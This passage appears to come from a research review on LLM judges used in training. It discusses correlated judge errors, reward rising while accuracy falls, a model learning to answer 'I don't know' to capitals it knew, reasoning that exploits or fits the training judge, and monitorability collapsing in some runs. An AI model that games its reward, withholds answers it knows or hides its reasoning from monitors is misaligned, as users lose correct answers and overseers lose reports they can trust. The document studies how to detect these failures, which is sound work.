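More accurate judges can share even more of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, on choosing the better of two responses. They were right 92% of the time on average, but together gave only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, against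 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did better.

Training against several judges has the same weakness. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reward was how confident four judge models were, on average, that its solution was right. Accuracy on school mathematics improved at first, then declined while the reward kept rising. One of the judges was the model being trained, which may have contributed to this, but the other three stayed fixed.

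### A category missing from the average

An average score can also hide the loss of almost all correct answers to one kind of question. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if a judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" scored 0.5. After training with one strict judge, Llama-3.1-8B said "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the capitals it had previously known of former states, such as Yugoslavia. It still answered almost all questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused.

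The loss came from eleven wrong verdicts among 750 training questions. The model had correctly answered twelve questions about former states, and the judge rejected all but one of those answers. Yue and Vance confirmed this by changing only the verdicts on such questions, which was enough to cause or prevent most of the loss. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges made the same mistake.

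The overall results did not reveal a problem. Models trained with strict judges declined to give an answer they knew on 25.5 of every 100 questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained to abstain equally often through random rejections. Yue and Vance also found that models applied a judge's preferences about the form of an answer to new questions. A consistency judge that wrongly rejected one style of reasoning might therefore teach a model to avoid that style everywhere.

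### Checks that would expose the loss

The table applies these lessons to a vision-language model trained for accuracy, robustness and consistency.

| Check | What to do | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Judge not used in training | Score responses with a different model, and have people label a sample | Reasoning that exploits the training judge |
| Intervention on the reasoning | Change the count, then let the model answer | A count written to fit the answer |
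| Unseen misleading input | Train with false captions, then test with false remarks from a user | A habit of rejecting captions |
| Every property at every checkpoint | Plot accuracy, robustness and consistency separately | A decline or swing between the first and last tests |
| Several random seeds | Repeat the whole training run | A failure that affects only some runs |
| Worst cases | Report each kind of question and alteration separately | A lost category |

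When scoring interventions, testers should count responses that openly correct the altered count separately from those that silently ignore it, as with the planted flaws in *RFEval*. The measures also need testing. Jia and colleagues compared two models whose reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence in 89.4% and 54.3% of cases. One of their measures of whether the reasoning was necessary ranked these models in the wrong order.

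The tests at each checkpoint have to be large enough to distinguish real changes from chance. Verma at first chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. One model scored 66.7% on the small trivia test and 55.6% on 500 trivia questions. Even 500 questions leave a margin of about four points. Former-state capitals made up about 2% of Yue and Vance's training questions, and a model could lose all its accuracy on a category of that size without a detectable change in overall accuracy. Testers would need a separate set of questions for each category they care about.

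Using several seeds matters most for detecting abrupt failures. In Yan and Hewitt's programming task, the 20-billion-parameter model's monitorability averaged 0.27 over three seeds with a standard deviation just as large, because in some runs the reasoning shrank to a few uninformative words. If a failure affects one run in five, an experiment with three seeds would still miss it about half the time.
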